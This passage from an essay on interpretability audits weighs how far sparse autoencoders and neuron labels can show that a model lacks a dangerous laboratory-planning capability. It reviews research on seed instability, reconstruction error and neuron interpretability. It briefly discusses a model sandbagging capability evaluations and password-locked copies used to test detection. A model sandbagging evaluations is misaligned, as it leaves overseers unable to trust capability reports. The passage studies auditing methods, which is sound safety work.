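The random seed that sets an SAE's initial weights affects which latents it learns. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in their seeds. They counted a latent as shared if its best match in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder (1 means the same direction). In SAEs with 131,000 latents for Llama 3 8B, only 30 percent were shared. For the much smaller Pythia 160M, the figure was 42 percent. When they trained nine SAEs for this model, about 35 percent of the latents in each appeared in none of the others.

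Many of the unshared latents had clear descriptions. One, for example, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Searching a single dictionary could therefore miss an interpretable latent that training with another seed would have produced. Paulo and Belrose conclude that a dictionary is a useful way to divide up the activations, not a complete list of the features the model uses.

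Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 latents, and found that a latent reappeared in another run about 75 percent of the time on average. Most latents appeared in nearly every run, but a smaller group appeared in almost none. The average may be higher because of the different model, the smaller dictionaries or the looser matching rule, which compared only decoder directions.

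The average is a poor guide to how many runs an audit needs. A latent that appears in 30 percent of runs has a 96 percent chance of appearing at least once in nine runs. One that appears in 5 percent of runs has only a 37 percent chance, and an audit would need 59 runs for a 95 percent chance of finding it.

Unstable latents were active less often than stable ones and more often responded to surface details such as fragments of words. Removing them did little damage to GPT-2's predictions, even when the researchers removed four unstable latents for every stable one to allow for the difference in frequency. This is reassuring for explaining how GPT-2 handles ordinary text, but a latent for a rare laboratory technique could contribute almost nothing to average performance and still be essential when someone asks about the technique.

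Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable latents from different runs lie in largely the same region of activation space. The runs may be using different axes for the same region, which makes the differences between seeds look less like pure noise. But the region's effective dimension is about 60 percent of that of the whole space, so knowing that a latent lies there does little to narrow a search.

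The researchers then pooled the latents from many runs, removed near-duplicates and built new dictionaries from the most stable ones. The new dictionaries reconstructed the activations about as well as ordinary SAEs. In a safety search, auditors should keep the whole pool, because the rare concept they are looking for might be among the unstable latents.

### Other widths, other units

Changing the size of a dictionary can also change how it divides up the same information. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE could use six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and activate two of them for a blue square. An SAE with nine latents could instead have one for each combination and activate only the "blue square" latent. Someone who searched the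 larger dictionary for "blue" would find no latent for it, although the network represents the colour.

Leask and colleagues found similar combinations in real dictionaries by training a second SAE on the directions that the first had learned. A latent for Einstein broke down into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". They also moved latents from larger GPT-2 dictionaries into smaller ones. Some additions improved the reconstruction, so the smaller dictionaries had been missing some information entirely. The researchers doubt that training larger SAEs is enough to produce a unique, complete list of basic features, and recommend trying several sizes for each task.

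Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are more hopeful. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, they propose that models do have basic features, and that larger dictionaries recover more of them, the most common first. They tested this on two embedding models, which turn text into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 percent of the directions in dictionaries with 4,096 latents also appeared in every larger dictionary, up to 131,072 latents. When they trained SAEs on different collections of text, pairs of dictionaries shared between 26 and 59 percent of their directions.

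As dictionaries grew, some general latents disappeared and then came back in still larger dictionaries. One latent for text beginning with "a" split into latents for "ab", "ap" and so on, then reappeared alongside them. When the researchers allowed the smaller dictionaries to use more latents at once, this temporary loss no longer occurred. Excessive sparsity may therefore have caused much of the splitting seen in earlier work.

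The theory is still bad news for anyone looking for rare dangers. It guarantees that a dictionary of m latents recovers feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C × T(m),

where pᵢ is how often the feature occurs, T(m) is the total frequency of all features less common than the m-th, and C is a constant. Suppose frequencies fall with the square of rank, so that the tenth most common feature is a hundredth as frequent as the first. T(m) is then roughly proportional to 1/m, and the guarantee covers about the √(m/C) most common features. With a million latents, that is about 1,000 features if C is 1, and fewer if C is larger. In simulations, Peng and colleagues recovered many more features than the guarantee covers. But in their theory as in Claude 3 Sonnet, the rarest features come last.

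### When true features can be identified at all

This assumes that the activations contain enough information to identify the true features. In *Complete or Sparse*, Zhou and Klindt (2026) prove when this holds for an idealised network that learns to classify inputs generated by hidden variables. Let n′ be the number of independent combinations of those variables that affect the correct label. If the network has at least n′ dimensions and reaches the lowest possible loss, the part of its activations that it uses for classification is a linear function of the variables. With fewer dimensions, the best solution is generally nonlinear, so the features don't lie along the straight directions that an SAE is designed to find. In their simulations with n′ = 8, nonlinear networks outperformed linear ones when both had fewer than eight dimensions, and the two performed about equally well with eight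 or more.

Even when the activations are linear in the variables, different variables could produce the same activations. If at most k variables are active at once, their values can be recovered uniquely as long as no combination of 2k or fewer directions cancels out. Consider again the three arrows at 120 degrees in a plane. They add up to zero, so

w₁ + w₂ = −w₃.

If variables can be negative, nobody can tell from the activations whether the first two are active or only the third is. The arrows therefore satisfy the condition for k = 1 but not for k = 2. Zhou and Klindt offer their result as an explanation of why SAEs can succeed, but it doesn't show that a particular SAE has found the variables. Auditors also can't check the conditions directly in a large language model, because they don't know its true variables.

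Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026), in *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, therefore ask for something that researchers can measure, namely whether repeated training produces the same dictionary and activates the same latents on the same inputs. They prove that a stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable activations. Imagine four latents whose directions satisfy

d₁ + d₂ = d₃ + d₄.

Two SAEs with this same dictionary could reconstruct an activation equally well, one using the first pair and the other using the second. If d₁ is the latent the auditors are worried about, they would see it active in one SAE and inactive in the other.

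Nelson and colleagues show that the activations become nearly unique if the directions in use are distinct enough and some other conditions hold. They check this only for combinations that occur in the data, so the guarantee doesn't cover unusual inputs that an attacker might find. Their modified SAEs were more stable and rebuilt activations more accurately than standard ones.

### Good descriptions of nearly random directions

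Auditors can't judge a dictionary only by how well its latents match their descriptions, as Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) show in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained ordinary SAEs and compared them with controls that could learn much less. In one control, each decoder direction started at random and had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting point.

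One language model described each latent from up to 15 passages that strongly activated it. A second model then used the description to predict which of 100 other passages would activate the latent. The ordinary SAEs scored 0.90 on this test and this control scored 0.87. The control did somewhat worse at identifying concepts from single latents (0.66 against 0.72) but slightly better at making targeted edits to the model's answers (0.73 against 0.72).

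A high description score is therefore weak evidence that a dictionary has found the features the model uses. If a developer reports that its latents have clear and accurate descriptions, auditors learn something about when those latents are active, but very little about which features the dictionary lacks.

The result doesn't show that trained SAEs learn nothing, because the control could learn too. Its directions could move by up to 37 degrees, so a direction that began perpendicular to a real feature could reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it, which is a strong resemblance in a space of thousands of dimensions. The control's encoder was also free to learn, and it determines when each latent is active, which is what the descriptions cover. When the researchers froze the encoder at random values, only about 30 percent of the latents scored above 0.7.

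The trained SAEs also rebuilt activations better than the controls in all 30 comparisons the researchers tested for statistical significance. They did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on identifying concepts and 20 of 30 on editing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their work as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. Developers who cite description scores should report the same scores for these controls.

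### A recall test

The most direct way to learn which features an SAE misses is to train it on data whose features are already known. Korznikov and colleagues did this with artificial activations made from 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE exactly 3,200 latents and set how many should be active. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, four types of SAE each explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Nearly all of the recovered features were among the most common.

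On artificial data where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9 percent of the features, while one of the other dictionary types recovered only three of 3,200. On real language models, TopK had no such advantage over the controls. Auditors therefore shouldn't apply a recall figure from artificial data to a real model, and need to run the test on the model they are judging.

For the laboratory planner, one team could list procedures that the model demonstrably knows, including some harmless, invented ones taught by fine-tuning. A second team would search the dictionary without seeing the list. The list should also include procedures that the model doesn't know, because otherwise a team could get a perfect score by reporting that it had found everything. The second team would have to submit its answers before learning which were right.

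The share found should be reported separately for common and rare procedures. The table gives invented results for 60 procedures that the model knows. The last column uses the earlier example's assumption that 90 percent of capable models and 20 percent of incapable ones contain the component.

| Frequency in ordinary text | Procedures present | Found | Share found | An empty search divides the odds of the capability by |
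|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 20 | 20 | 100% | 8.0 |
| Less common | 20 | 17 | 85% | 3.5 |
| Rare | 20 | 8 | 40% | 1.4 |
| All | 60 | 45 | 75% | 2.6 |

An auditor who used the overall figure of 75 percent for a rare danger would overstate the evidence. Even the 40 percent figure is uncertain because it comes from finding 8 of 20 concepts, so the true share could be as low as 22 percent at 95 percent confidence. In that case, a search that found nothing would divide the odds that the danger is present by only about 1.2.

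The planted procedures must also be as hard to find as the real danger. If fine-tuning repeats an invented procedure thousands of times, the model may represent it more strongly than something that appeared twice in its training data. If the SAE's training text mentions the procedure far more often than it would mention the real danger, the SAE is more likely to learn a latent for it. Auditors should therefore match both frequencies to those of the real danger as closely as they can, and train the SAE with the same settings and amount of text as the one used for the safety claim. They should also repeat the test on SAEs trained with different random seeds, since a procedure found in one dictionary may be missing from another.

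## What the unexplained part of the activations contains

A recall test measures how many known concepts a dictionary covers. The SAE's reconstruction error gives a rougher indication of what is missing, but nobody has to name a concept first. When an SAE rebuilds an activation vector h as ĥ, it leaves a residual,

e = h − ĥ,

which researchers also call dark matter. The usual measure of its size is the fraction of variance unexplained,

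FVU = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² ÷ average of ‖h − h̄‖²,

where h̄ is the mean activation. Perfect reconstruction gives an FVU of 0, and an SAE that always returned the mean would score 1. According to Shi and colleagues, the three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet each explained at least 65 percent of the variance at their layer, which leaves up to 35 percent in the residual.

A few unusual tokens can distort this average. In most layers of GPT-2, the first token of a text has activations more than ten times as long as those of later tokens. Suppose one token in 100 has an activation ten times as long as the rest. That token then contributes about half of the total squared length. If the SAE reconstructs it perfectly and misses 40 percent of the variance on the other 99, the FVU is only about 0.20.

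*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a fix in which researchers remove the one direction that dominates the variance, train the SAE on what is left, and restore the direction before the language model continues its computation. SAEs trained this way reconstructed the rest of the activations more accurately, and on GPT-2 about 84 percent of the improvement came from ordinary tokens. An FVU is therefore hard to interpret unless the developer states which tokens it covers and how much the activations with the largest norms contribute to it.

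### Why the error seems to level off

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, trained SAEs of many sizes on GPT-2 and GPT-4. They expected the error to fall towards zero as the number of latents n grew, because a large enough autoencoder can rebuild any activation. A power law, A × n^(−α), would describe such a decline. But their measurements fitted much better when they added a constant:

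error = A × n^(−α) + c.

They don't fully understand why the constant is needed, but they hypothesize that activations contain some components with much less structure than others. As an extreme case, they trained SAEs on random noise with 768 dimensions. The exponent α was about 0.04, compared with 0.26 for GPT-2 activations of similar dimension. At those rates, halving the error takes about 14 times as many latents for GPT-2 and about 34 million times as many for noise. If part of an activation resembles noise, its share of the error will look constant over any range of sizes that researchers can train in practice. Such a part would also have no short description, which is a problem for proofs about a network as well as for dictionaries.

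The constant also depends on how many latents may be active at once. The formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4 implies a constant of about 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. A developer can therefore lower the FVU by allowing more active latents, but this makes the list to read for each token longer. Gao and colleagues also point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could rebuild every activation with a single latent, by having one for every direction. Such a dictionary would leave no residual, but its list of latents would explain nothing about the activations.

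### Predicting the error

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, tested whether linear formulas could predict the residual from the original activation. They ran public SAEs on activations from Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, then fitted the formulas on 150,000 activations and tested them on another 97,000.

A feature missing from the dictionary would make such a prediction possible. Suppose an activation h is the sum of three features with perpendicular directions of length one, and the dictionary has latents for only the first two. The residual is then f₃w₃, where f₃ is the third feature's strength and w₃ is its direction. Since f₃ = h·w₃, the residual equals (h·w₃)w₃, which is a linear function of h. The squared length of the residual is f₃². If the third feature is always either off or at strength 1, f₃² equals f₃, so the squared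 length is also a linear function of h.

Other errors don't follow a linear formula. For example, if an SAE omits a feature when its strength is below 1 and reconstructs it perfectly above 1, the residual grows with the feature's strength up to 1 and then drops to zero.

Engels and colleagues measured their predictions by R², the share of variance that a prediction explains on new data. For the squared length of the residual, R² was between 0.70 and 0.95. For the residual vector, it was between 0.15 and 0.72, and lower for dictionaries that were wider or had more active latents. The formula did more than correct for SAEs' tendency to return vectors that are slightly too short. That correction alone could score well, but its predictions would point in nearly the same direction as h, and the actual predictions had a cosine similarity with h of only about 0.5.

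Shi and colleagues caution that the R² in the vector result is an average over the coordinates of the residual. An R² of 0.5 therefore doesn't mean that half the dark matter is predictable. If one coordinate has 99 percent of the variance and an R² of 0.1, and another has 1 percent and an R² of 0.9, the average is 0.5, but the formula explains only about 11 percent of the total variance.

Engels and colleagues then split each residual into a linear error, which the formula predicts, and a nonlinear error, which is the rest. In the middle layers of both Gemma models, wider SAEs with the same number of active latents had less linear error but about the same amount of nonlinear error. In the other layers they examined, the nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, although they had fewer SAEs to compare there.

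If the linear error consists mostly of features that don't yet have a latent, a new SAE should learn it more easily than the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues tested this with a dictionary of about 16,000 latents for Gemma 2 9B. Its error split into linear and nonlinear parts of roughly equal size, and they trained a new SAE on each. Both SAEs left more than half the variance unexplained, 54 percent for the linear error and 59 percent for the nonlinear error. Descriptions of the latents also predicted when they were active about five percentage points better for the linear error. These differences are in the expected direction but modest.

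Finally, the researchers measured how much each part of the error affects the language model's predictions. Replacing the activations at one layer with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss, meaning that the model gave lower probabilities to the words that came next. Adding back either the linear or the nonlinear error reduced the loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part, though the linear error perhaps helped slightly more than expected. The nonlinear error is therefore not just noise with no effect on the model's predictions.

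Engels and colleagues suggest that the residual has three sources:

residual = features without a latent + dense structure + errors introduced by the SAE

Dense structure means anything that a few directions can't capture, including noise. The researchers tested this account on artificial activations made from SAE reconstructions, because they knew exactly which latents had produced them. Their estimate of dense structure rose with the amount of noise they added to the activations (correlation 0.98), and their estimate of introduced error rose with the amount they added to the SAE's output (correlation 0.90). They concluded that the linear error is probably mostly missing features and dense structure, while the nonlinear error is mostly the SAE's own mistakes. But the method did not work on artificial activations built from random directions, so the conclusion depends on real features being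 arranged somewhat like an SAE's latents.

This account is partly reassuring for a safety search. Wider dictionaries reduce the linear error, where the missing features probably are. The nonlinear error may consist largely of features that the dictionary contains but whose strength the SAE got wrong. Auditors still can't treat the nonlinear error as harmless, because it affects the model's predictions and nobody has ruled out that it also contains missing features.

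When Engels and colleagues replaced the encoder with a search for the best combination of existing latents for each activation, the total unexplained variance fell by 3 to 5 percent, but the nonlinear error hardly changed. They also found that large SAEs do badly on mostly the same tokens as small ones. An SAE with an average FVU of 0.22 could therefore have an FVU of 0.60 on laboratory procedures, and making it wider might not help much there. Developers should report the FVU separately for text about the danger in question.

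### Extending the curve to a billion latents

For layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, Engels and colleagues fitted the formula

FVU = 0.186 + 2.708 × width^(−0.317),

where width is the number of latents. The table shows what it gives for several sizes.

| Latents | Part that shrinks with width | Constant | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.125 | 0.186 | 0.31 |
| 131,072 | 0.065 | 0.186 | 0.25 |
| 1 million | 0.034 | 0.186 | 0.22 |
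| 1 billion | 0.004 | 0.186 | 0.19 |

Going from a million latents to a billion would explain only another 3 percent of the variance, at the cost of trillions more weights.

The floor of 0.186 is an extrapolation. The widest dictionaries in the data have about a million latents, so the last row of the table assumes that the trend continues for another factor of 1,000. A power law without a constant that passes through 0.31 at 16,384 latents and 0.22 at a million stays within about 0.01 of the fitted curve between those sizes. At a billion latents, it gives about 0.12 instead of 0.19, and it approaches zero as the number of latents grows. Gao and colleagues' better fit with a constant is evidence that the curve flattens, but it doesn't establish the curve's limit.

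Even if the error floor is real, some of it may come from curvature rather than missing concepts, as Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) propose in *The Geometric Wall*. If a model represents a quantity as a position along a curve, an SAE has to approximate the curve with straight pieces, and the gap between them is error. The researchers created 150 artificial sets of activations that varied in curvature and number of dimensions. More dimensions made the error fall more slowly as the dictionary grew, and more curvature left a larger error with the largest dictionary. The SAEs rebuilt the perfectly flat sets almost exactly.

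Zaher and colleagues also analysed 844 public SAEs covering all 68 layers of two Gemma models. Only six layers had SAEs of enough different widths to estimate a floor. Within each model, the estimated floor was higher at layers with more curvature and more dimensions. This fits the artificial results, but the researchers call the evidence suggestive. They leave open whether the floor would remain with unlimited width. Shi and colleagues note that curvature alone doesn't establish a floor, since more latents can always approximate a curve more closely.

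### Three different measures

Reports on interpretability use "unexplained" for several quantities. Fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) measures how much of the variance in a model's activations a sparse autoencoder (SAE) fails to reconstruct. Circuit tracing, which follows the steps a model takes on a particular prompt, produces a similar-looking figure of 39 percent, but that figure measures something else.

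In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of an 18-layer language model with a transcoder. A transcoder resembles an SAE, but it reproduces a network component's output instead of its own input. When the transcoder replaced those components at every layer, its errors accumulated. The resulting model chose the same next token as the original on only 50 percent of test prompts, although the researchers had left out prompts on which the original was very confident.

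To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues therefore add the errors back in. They draw a graph whose nodes include active latents and error nodes, which contain the difference between a component's true output and the transcoder's approximation. The graph then reproduces the original model's output exactly. Error nodes have arrows leading out but none leading in, so the graph shows that an error affected the answer but not what caused the error.

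The researchers traced the paths from the prompt to the answer and weighted them by strength. With their largest transcoder, 61 percent of the weighted paths were free of error nodes. With separate transcoders for each layer and the same total number of latents, only 37 percent were.

Much of that improvement may come from shorter paths. The average path length fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3 in the better transcoder, because a single latent can affect many later layers directly. If errors blocked a fifth of the influence at each step, 60 percent would remain after 2.3 steps and 44 percent after 3.7. The 39 percent therefore depends both on how the researchers drew the graph and on how much of the model they had failed to explain.

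In a companion study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Anthropic's researchers estimated that tracing gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This is another often-quoted figure, and it is a judgement about whole explanations. Shi and colleagues stress that none of these measures can be converted into another. Readers can find a graph satisfying even though many of its paths run through error nodes, and an SAE with a low FVU can be useless for tracing if the small error it leaves affects every later step.

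### Small components with large effects

FVU can be a poor guide to importance because a model doesn't always rely on directions in proportion to their variance. An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 found a large mismatch between a direction's variance and how much the model relied on it.

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, developed a method called the Jacobian lens. For each word or part of a word in the model's vocabulary, it finds a direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to produce that token, now or later in the text. The method starts from the average effect of small changes at a layer on the final layer:

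J = average of ∂(final activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

The average covers 1,000 prompts and all later positions in the text, so it favours directions that affect what the model says in many contexts.

The researchers then computed a vector for each of many concepts by recording the model's activations after the request "Tell me about [concept]" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They approximated each concept vector with at most 16 lens directions. This approximation typically accounted for only 6 to 7 percent of the vector's variance.

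To compare the two components, they asked the model to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. Before it answered, they edited its activations to replace its choice with another item, for example soccer with rugby. They kept the edits the same size for both components. The new item reached the model's five most likely answers in 59 percent of trials when they swapped the small lens components, and in 5 percent when they swapped the much larger remainders.

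The lens was designed to find directions that affect the model's words, so one would expect it to do well on a naming task. Making the edits the same size also favoured the small component. It was naturally only about a quarter as long as the remainder, so the researchers had to amplify it nearly four times as much. The experiment therefore shows that the small component had much more effect for its size, but not that it would have had more effect at its natural strength. Still, when Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the model's lens components, its fluency largely survived but it got worse at the more complex internal reasoning that a laboratory planner would need.

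*A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens* (2026) proves that a direction selected by the lens can explain arbitrarily little or arbitrarily much of the variance in the activations. This is because the lens selects directions that have a large effect on the output consistently across contexts, regardless of how much the activations vary along them.

A small residual can therefore contain an important feature, especially a rare one. Suppose a feature is active on one token in a million and accounts for 20 percent of the variance on those tokens. Its share of the total variance is about 2 in 10 million. Even an SAE with an FVU of 0.1 percent, far better than any in the table above, could be missing 5,000 such features.

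A large residual may also be harmless. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which editing the direction with the most variance at one site had no effect on a model's output after the first token. One dictionary used 593 latents for that direction, while a second, trained to preserve the model's output, used two. If the second dictionary rebuilt that direction poorly, it would have a higher FVU without losing anything the model needed.

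It isn't known how often SAE residuals contain the kind of small, influential component that the Jacobian lens finds. Gurnee and colleagues compared the lens with the directions in a dictionary, but did not test how much of the lens component remains when an SAE reconstructs the activations. Auditors can test more directly whether the residual matters by removing it and seeing what the model can still do.

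### Testing the capability on the reconstruction

Someone judging a claim based on a dictionary should ask the developer to repeat the dangerous-capability evaluation with ĥ in place of h. At every token, including those the model writes, the software would pass the chosen layer's activations through the SAE and run the later layers on the reconstruction, without access to the residual.

Researchers already do this with ordinary text, but the usual score overstates how good the reconstruction is. It compares the increase in loss with the increase from setting all the activations to zero. Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 normally, 12.0 with zeros and 2.18 with the reconstruction. The SAE has "recovered" 98.2 percent of the loss, mainly because zeros are so damaging. Gao and colleagues' largest SAE for GPT-4, with 16 million latents, also scored 98.2 percent. But with that SAE's reconstruction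 in place, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 percent of GPT-4's computing power.

Average loss is also a poor measure of a particular skill, since most tokens have nothing to do with it. A capability benchmark is more informative. *Line of Sight* (2025) replaced the image information in a model that handles both pictures and text, and the model's accuracy on three visual question-answering benchmarks fell only slightly. That is encouraging, but answering questions about pictures may depend less on rare details than writing a long laboratory plan does.

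The evaluation needs harmless tasks of similar length and difficulty for comparison, because any damage to the activations can make a model worse at everything. For the laboratory planner, these tasks could be ordinary procedures. The table gives invented success rates for the original model and for the same model running on the reconstruction.

| Dangerous procedures, original → reconstruction | Ordinary procedures, original → reconstruction | Conclusion |
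|---|---|---|
| 40% → 38% | 60% → 58% | The reconstruction carries what the later layers need |
| 40% → 5% | 60% → 57% | The residual contains something specific to the dangerous procedures |
| 40% → 5% | 60% → 8% | The substitution damages planning in general |
| 0% → 0% | 60% → 57% | The test is uninformative about the dangerous procedures |
| 0% → 15% | 60% → 57% | The original test understated the model's ability |

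If the planner keeps its ability, the dictionary's latents carry enough information for the task, so auditors have a reason to study them. The auditors still have to recognise the dangerous combination of latents. The result applies only to the layer tested. If the model recalls a crucial temperature at a later layer, its plans can survive the substitution even though no latent at the tested layer represents that temperature. The developer should therefore repeat the test at several layers, one at a time so that the errors don't accumulate as they did in Ameisen and colleagues' replacement model.

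If the planner loses its ability only on the dangerous procedures, auditors should not accept a search of that dictionary as evidence that the capability is absent. The residual contains something the capability depends on, so auditors could read every latent correctly without finding it.

A general loss of ability is harder to interpret. Slightly lower reliability at each step can ruin a long plan, so graders should score the individual steps as well as the whole plan. The developer can also test a change to the activations that is the same size as the SAE's error but unrelated to the SAE. The direction of this change matters, because Engels and colleagues cite work in which SAE errors did more damage than random changes of equal size, but no more than changes pointing from one real activation towards another. If a change towards another real activation does as much harm as the substitution,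 the lost ability is weak evidence of what the residual contains.

A developer is most likely to face the row with two zeros, because developers normally claim that a capability is absent from a model that has failed the evaluation. A model that can't do the task with its full activations will usually fail with the reconstruction too, so the developer needs a copy that has the capability, such as a password-locked version with the password supplied, and a dictionary trained on that copy in the same way. If the copy loses the capability when the reconstruction replaces its activations, the method can miss the capability, and finding nothing in the original model's dictionary is weak evidence that it is absent.

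A rise from zero is cause for alarm. It could mean that the model was sandbagging and the SAE failed to reproduce whatever was suppressing its performance, so the developer should return to elicitation before claiming that the capability is absent.

Detecting small differences takes many trials. If the original planner succeeds 40 percent of the time and graders assess 300 plans in each condition, the measured change is uncertain by about 8 percentage points either way. A measured drop from 40 to 38 percent is then consistent with losing none of the ability or a quarter of it.

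When the dangerous procedures depend on the residual, the developer can look for the missing part by adding back the linear and nonlinear errors separately, as Engels and colleagues did. If the linear error restores the planner's success rate, the dictionary probably lacks a feature, and a specialised SAE trained on text about the procedure might find it. If only the nonlinear error restores it, a larger dictionary may not help, and the auditors will need a method that doesn't depend on rebuilding the activations from a few latents.

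## Accounting for the whole network through neurons, weights and proofs

An SAE leaves a residual because it replaces a layer's activations with an approximation. Auditors could avoid the approximation by studying the network's own neurons or weights, or by proving a statement about its outputs without listing features. If such a method covered the whole network, finding nothing dangerous would be much stronger evidence that a capability is absent.

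### Neurons with one job

In a typical language model, each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between positions in the text, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the information at each position. Both add their results to the residual stream, a vector that later layers read. The MLP's hidden units are its neurons. Neuron i has an activation aᵢ, which varies with the input, and a fixed output vector vᵢ. The MLP adds

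a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

to the stream. This sum is exact, so the neurons account for everything an MLP contributes.

Many researchers gave up on neurons because they seemed polysemantic, with each responding to several unrelated things. Superposition was the leading explanation. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of the AI company Goodfire, who had helped make the original case for superposition, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was a misdiagnosis. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. He now thinks it detects a V shape that both share, according to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026). Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99 to 100 percent are when the model has later improvements to the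 architecture and the same size and training data.

In language models, Cammarata mostly finds neurons in which one job grew out of another. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, so it can add or subtract its output vector, and he counts the two signs as separate poles. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, he estimates that roughly 90 percent of poles have one main job and another 7 percent have two related jobs. He does not yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

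These percentages depend on what counts as one job, and on how weak an activation must be before auditors ignore it. A neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. Cammarata's tool assigned this neuron unrelated jobs because it used only the preceding text and missed that the neuron often activates before the word "boat". Counting only strong activations, he estimates from small samples that about 97 percent of neurons aren't arbitrary mixtures. He considers a single score too crude to rely on, but included one because early reviewers wanted a rough number.

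Even if a model's neurons have no superposition, it may persist elsewhere. Shi and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons and superposition are different things. Two features with directions (1, 1)/√2 and (1, −1)/√2 are perpendicular, so they don't overlap, yet both neurons of a two-neuron layer respond to both features. Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons. Suppose a plane holds three feature directions, 120 degrees apart, and three ReLU neurons each read one of them. Each neuron then represents a single feature, although the plane holds three features in two dimensions. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects real models to resemble this second case, with compression in the residual stream but not in the MLP neurons.

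### Replies and follow-up measurements

*Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* reports that several researchers thought the essay claimed too much. Chris Potts of Stanford University called it little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 percent of a leading model's internals. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the overall picture much. He also objected that the essay uses the word "readable" too broadly, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026). Hilton's figure doesn't directly contradict Cammarata's, because someone could describe the main job of 90 percent of a model's neurons and still understand very little of how they work together to produce an answer.

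Some evidence already supported studying neurons directly. In January, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) had found that neurons describe a model's computation about as sparsely as SAEs do. In November, Goodfire followed the essay with a technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026). It studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many small MLPs, called experts. Switching off the weakest 92.2 percent of the experts' activations on each token raised the model's loss by only 2.9 percent. Most neurons had either one function or one that mattered far more than the rest.

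The researchers then had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given the description, a judge model was 95 percent accurate at distinguishing passages that activated the neuron from random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched off a neuron and replaced its strong activations with values predicted from the description. This repaired 73 percent of the damage that such a replacement could repair.

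The neurons leave no error in the sum, but their descriptions leave a new kind of residual, the remaining 27 percent. Auditors searching for a dangerous capability would mostly read those descriptions. Tigges and colleagues also report that some neurons are polysemantic, and their appendix includes a Colorado neuron with a rare mode for tornadoes. A dangerous function could likewise be a rare mode of a neuron whose main function is harmless.

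A description can also be accurate about when a neuron activates but omit what it does. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that pushes the model towards the word "John" on questions about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and about the author of the fourth Gospel. The automated description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Auditors should therefore search neurons' output vectors as well. The results for output vectors are encouraging, because a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or fewer of the sampled cases.

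*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to stay within the 2.9 percent rise in loss. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed falls from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. At one minute per neuron, a human auditor would need more than two working years to read the neurons the largest model needs for one token. AI agents could read them much faster, but would still have to work out how the neurons combine.

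inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's figure of 92.2 percent leaves out an expert that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, and needs about 12 percent if all of them compete for places in a single ranking. These are still small shares. inneratom-ai has not yet published its test of the claim that 90 percent of poles have one main job.

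### What a full set of neuron labels would leave open

Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million MLP neurons, or 3.3 million poles. If 2 to 4 percent of the poles have no known function, that is 66,000 to 131,000 poles. They might all be harmless, but auditors can't assume that they resemble the rest. A pole may be hard to understand for the same reason that it matters, for example because it activates only on specialised text that the audit included little of.

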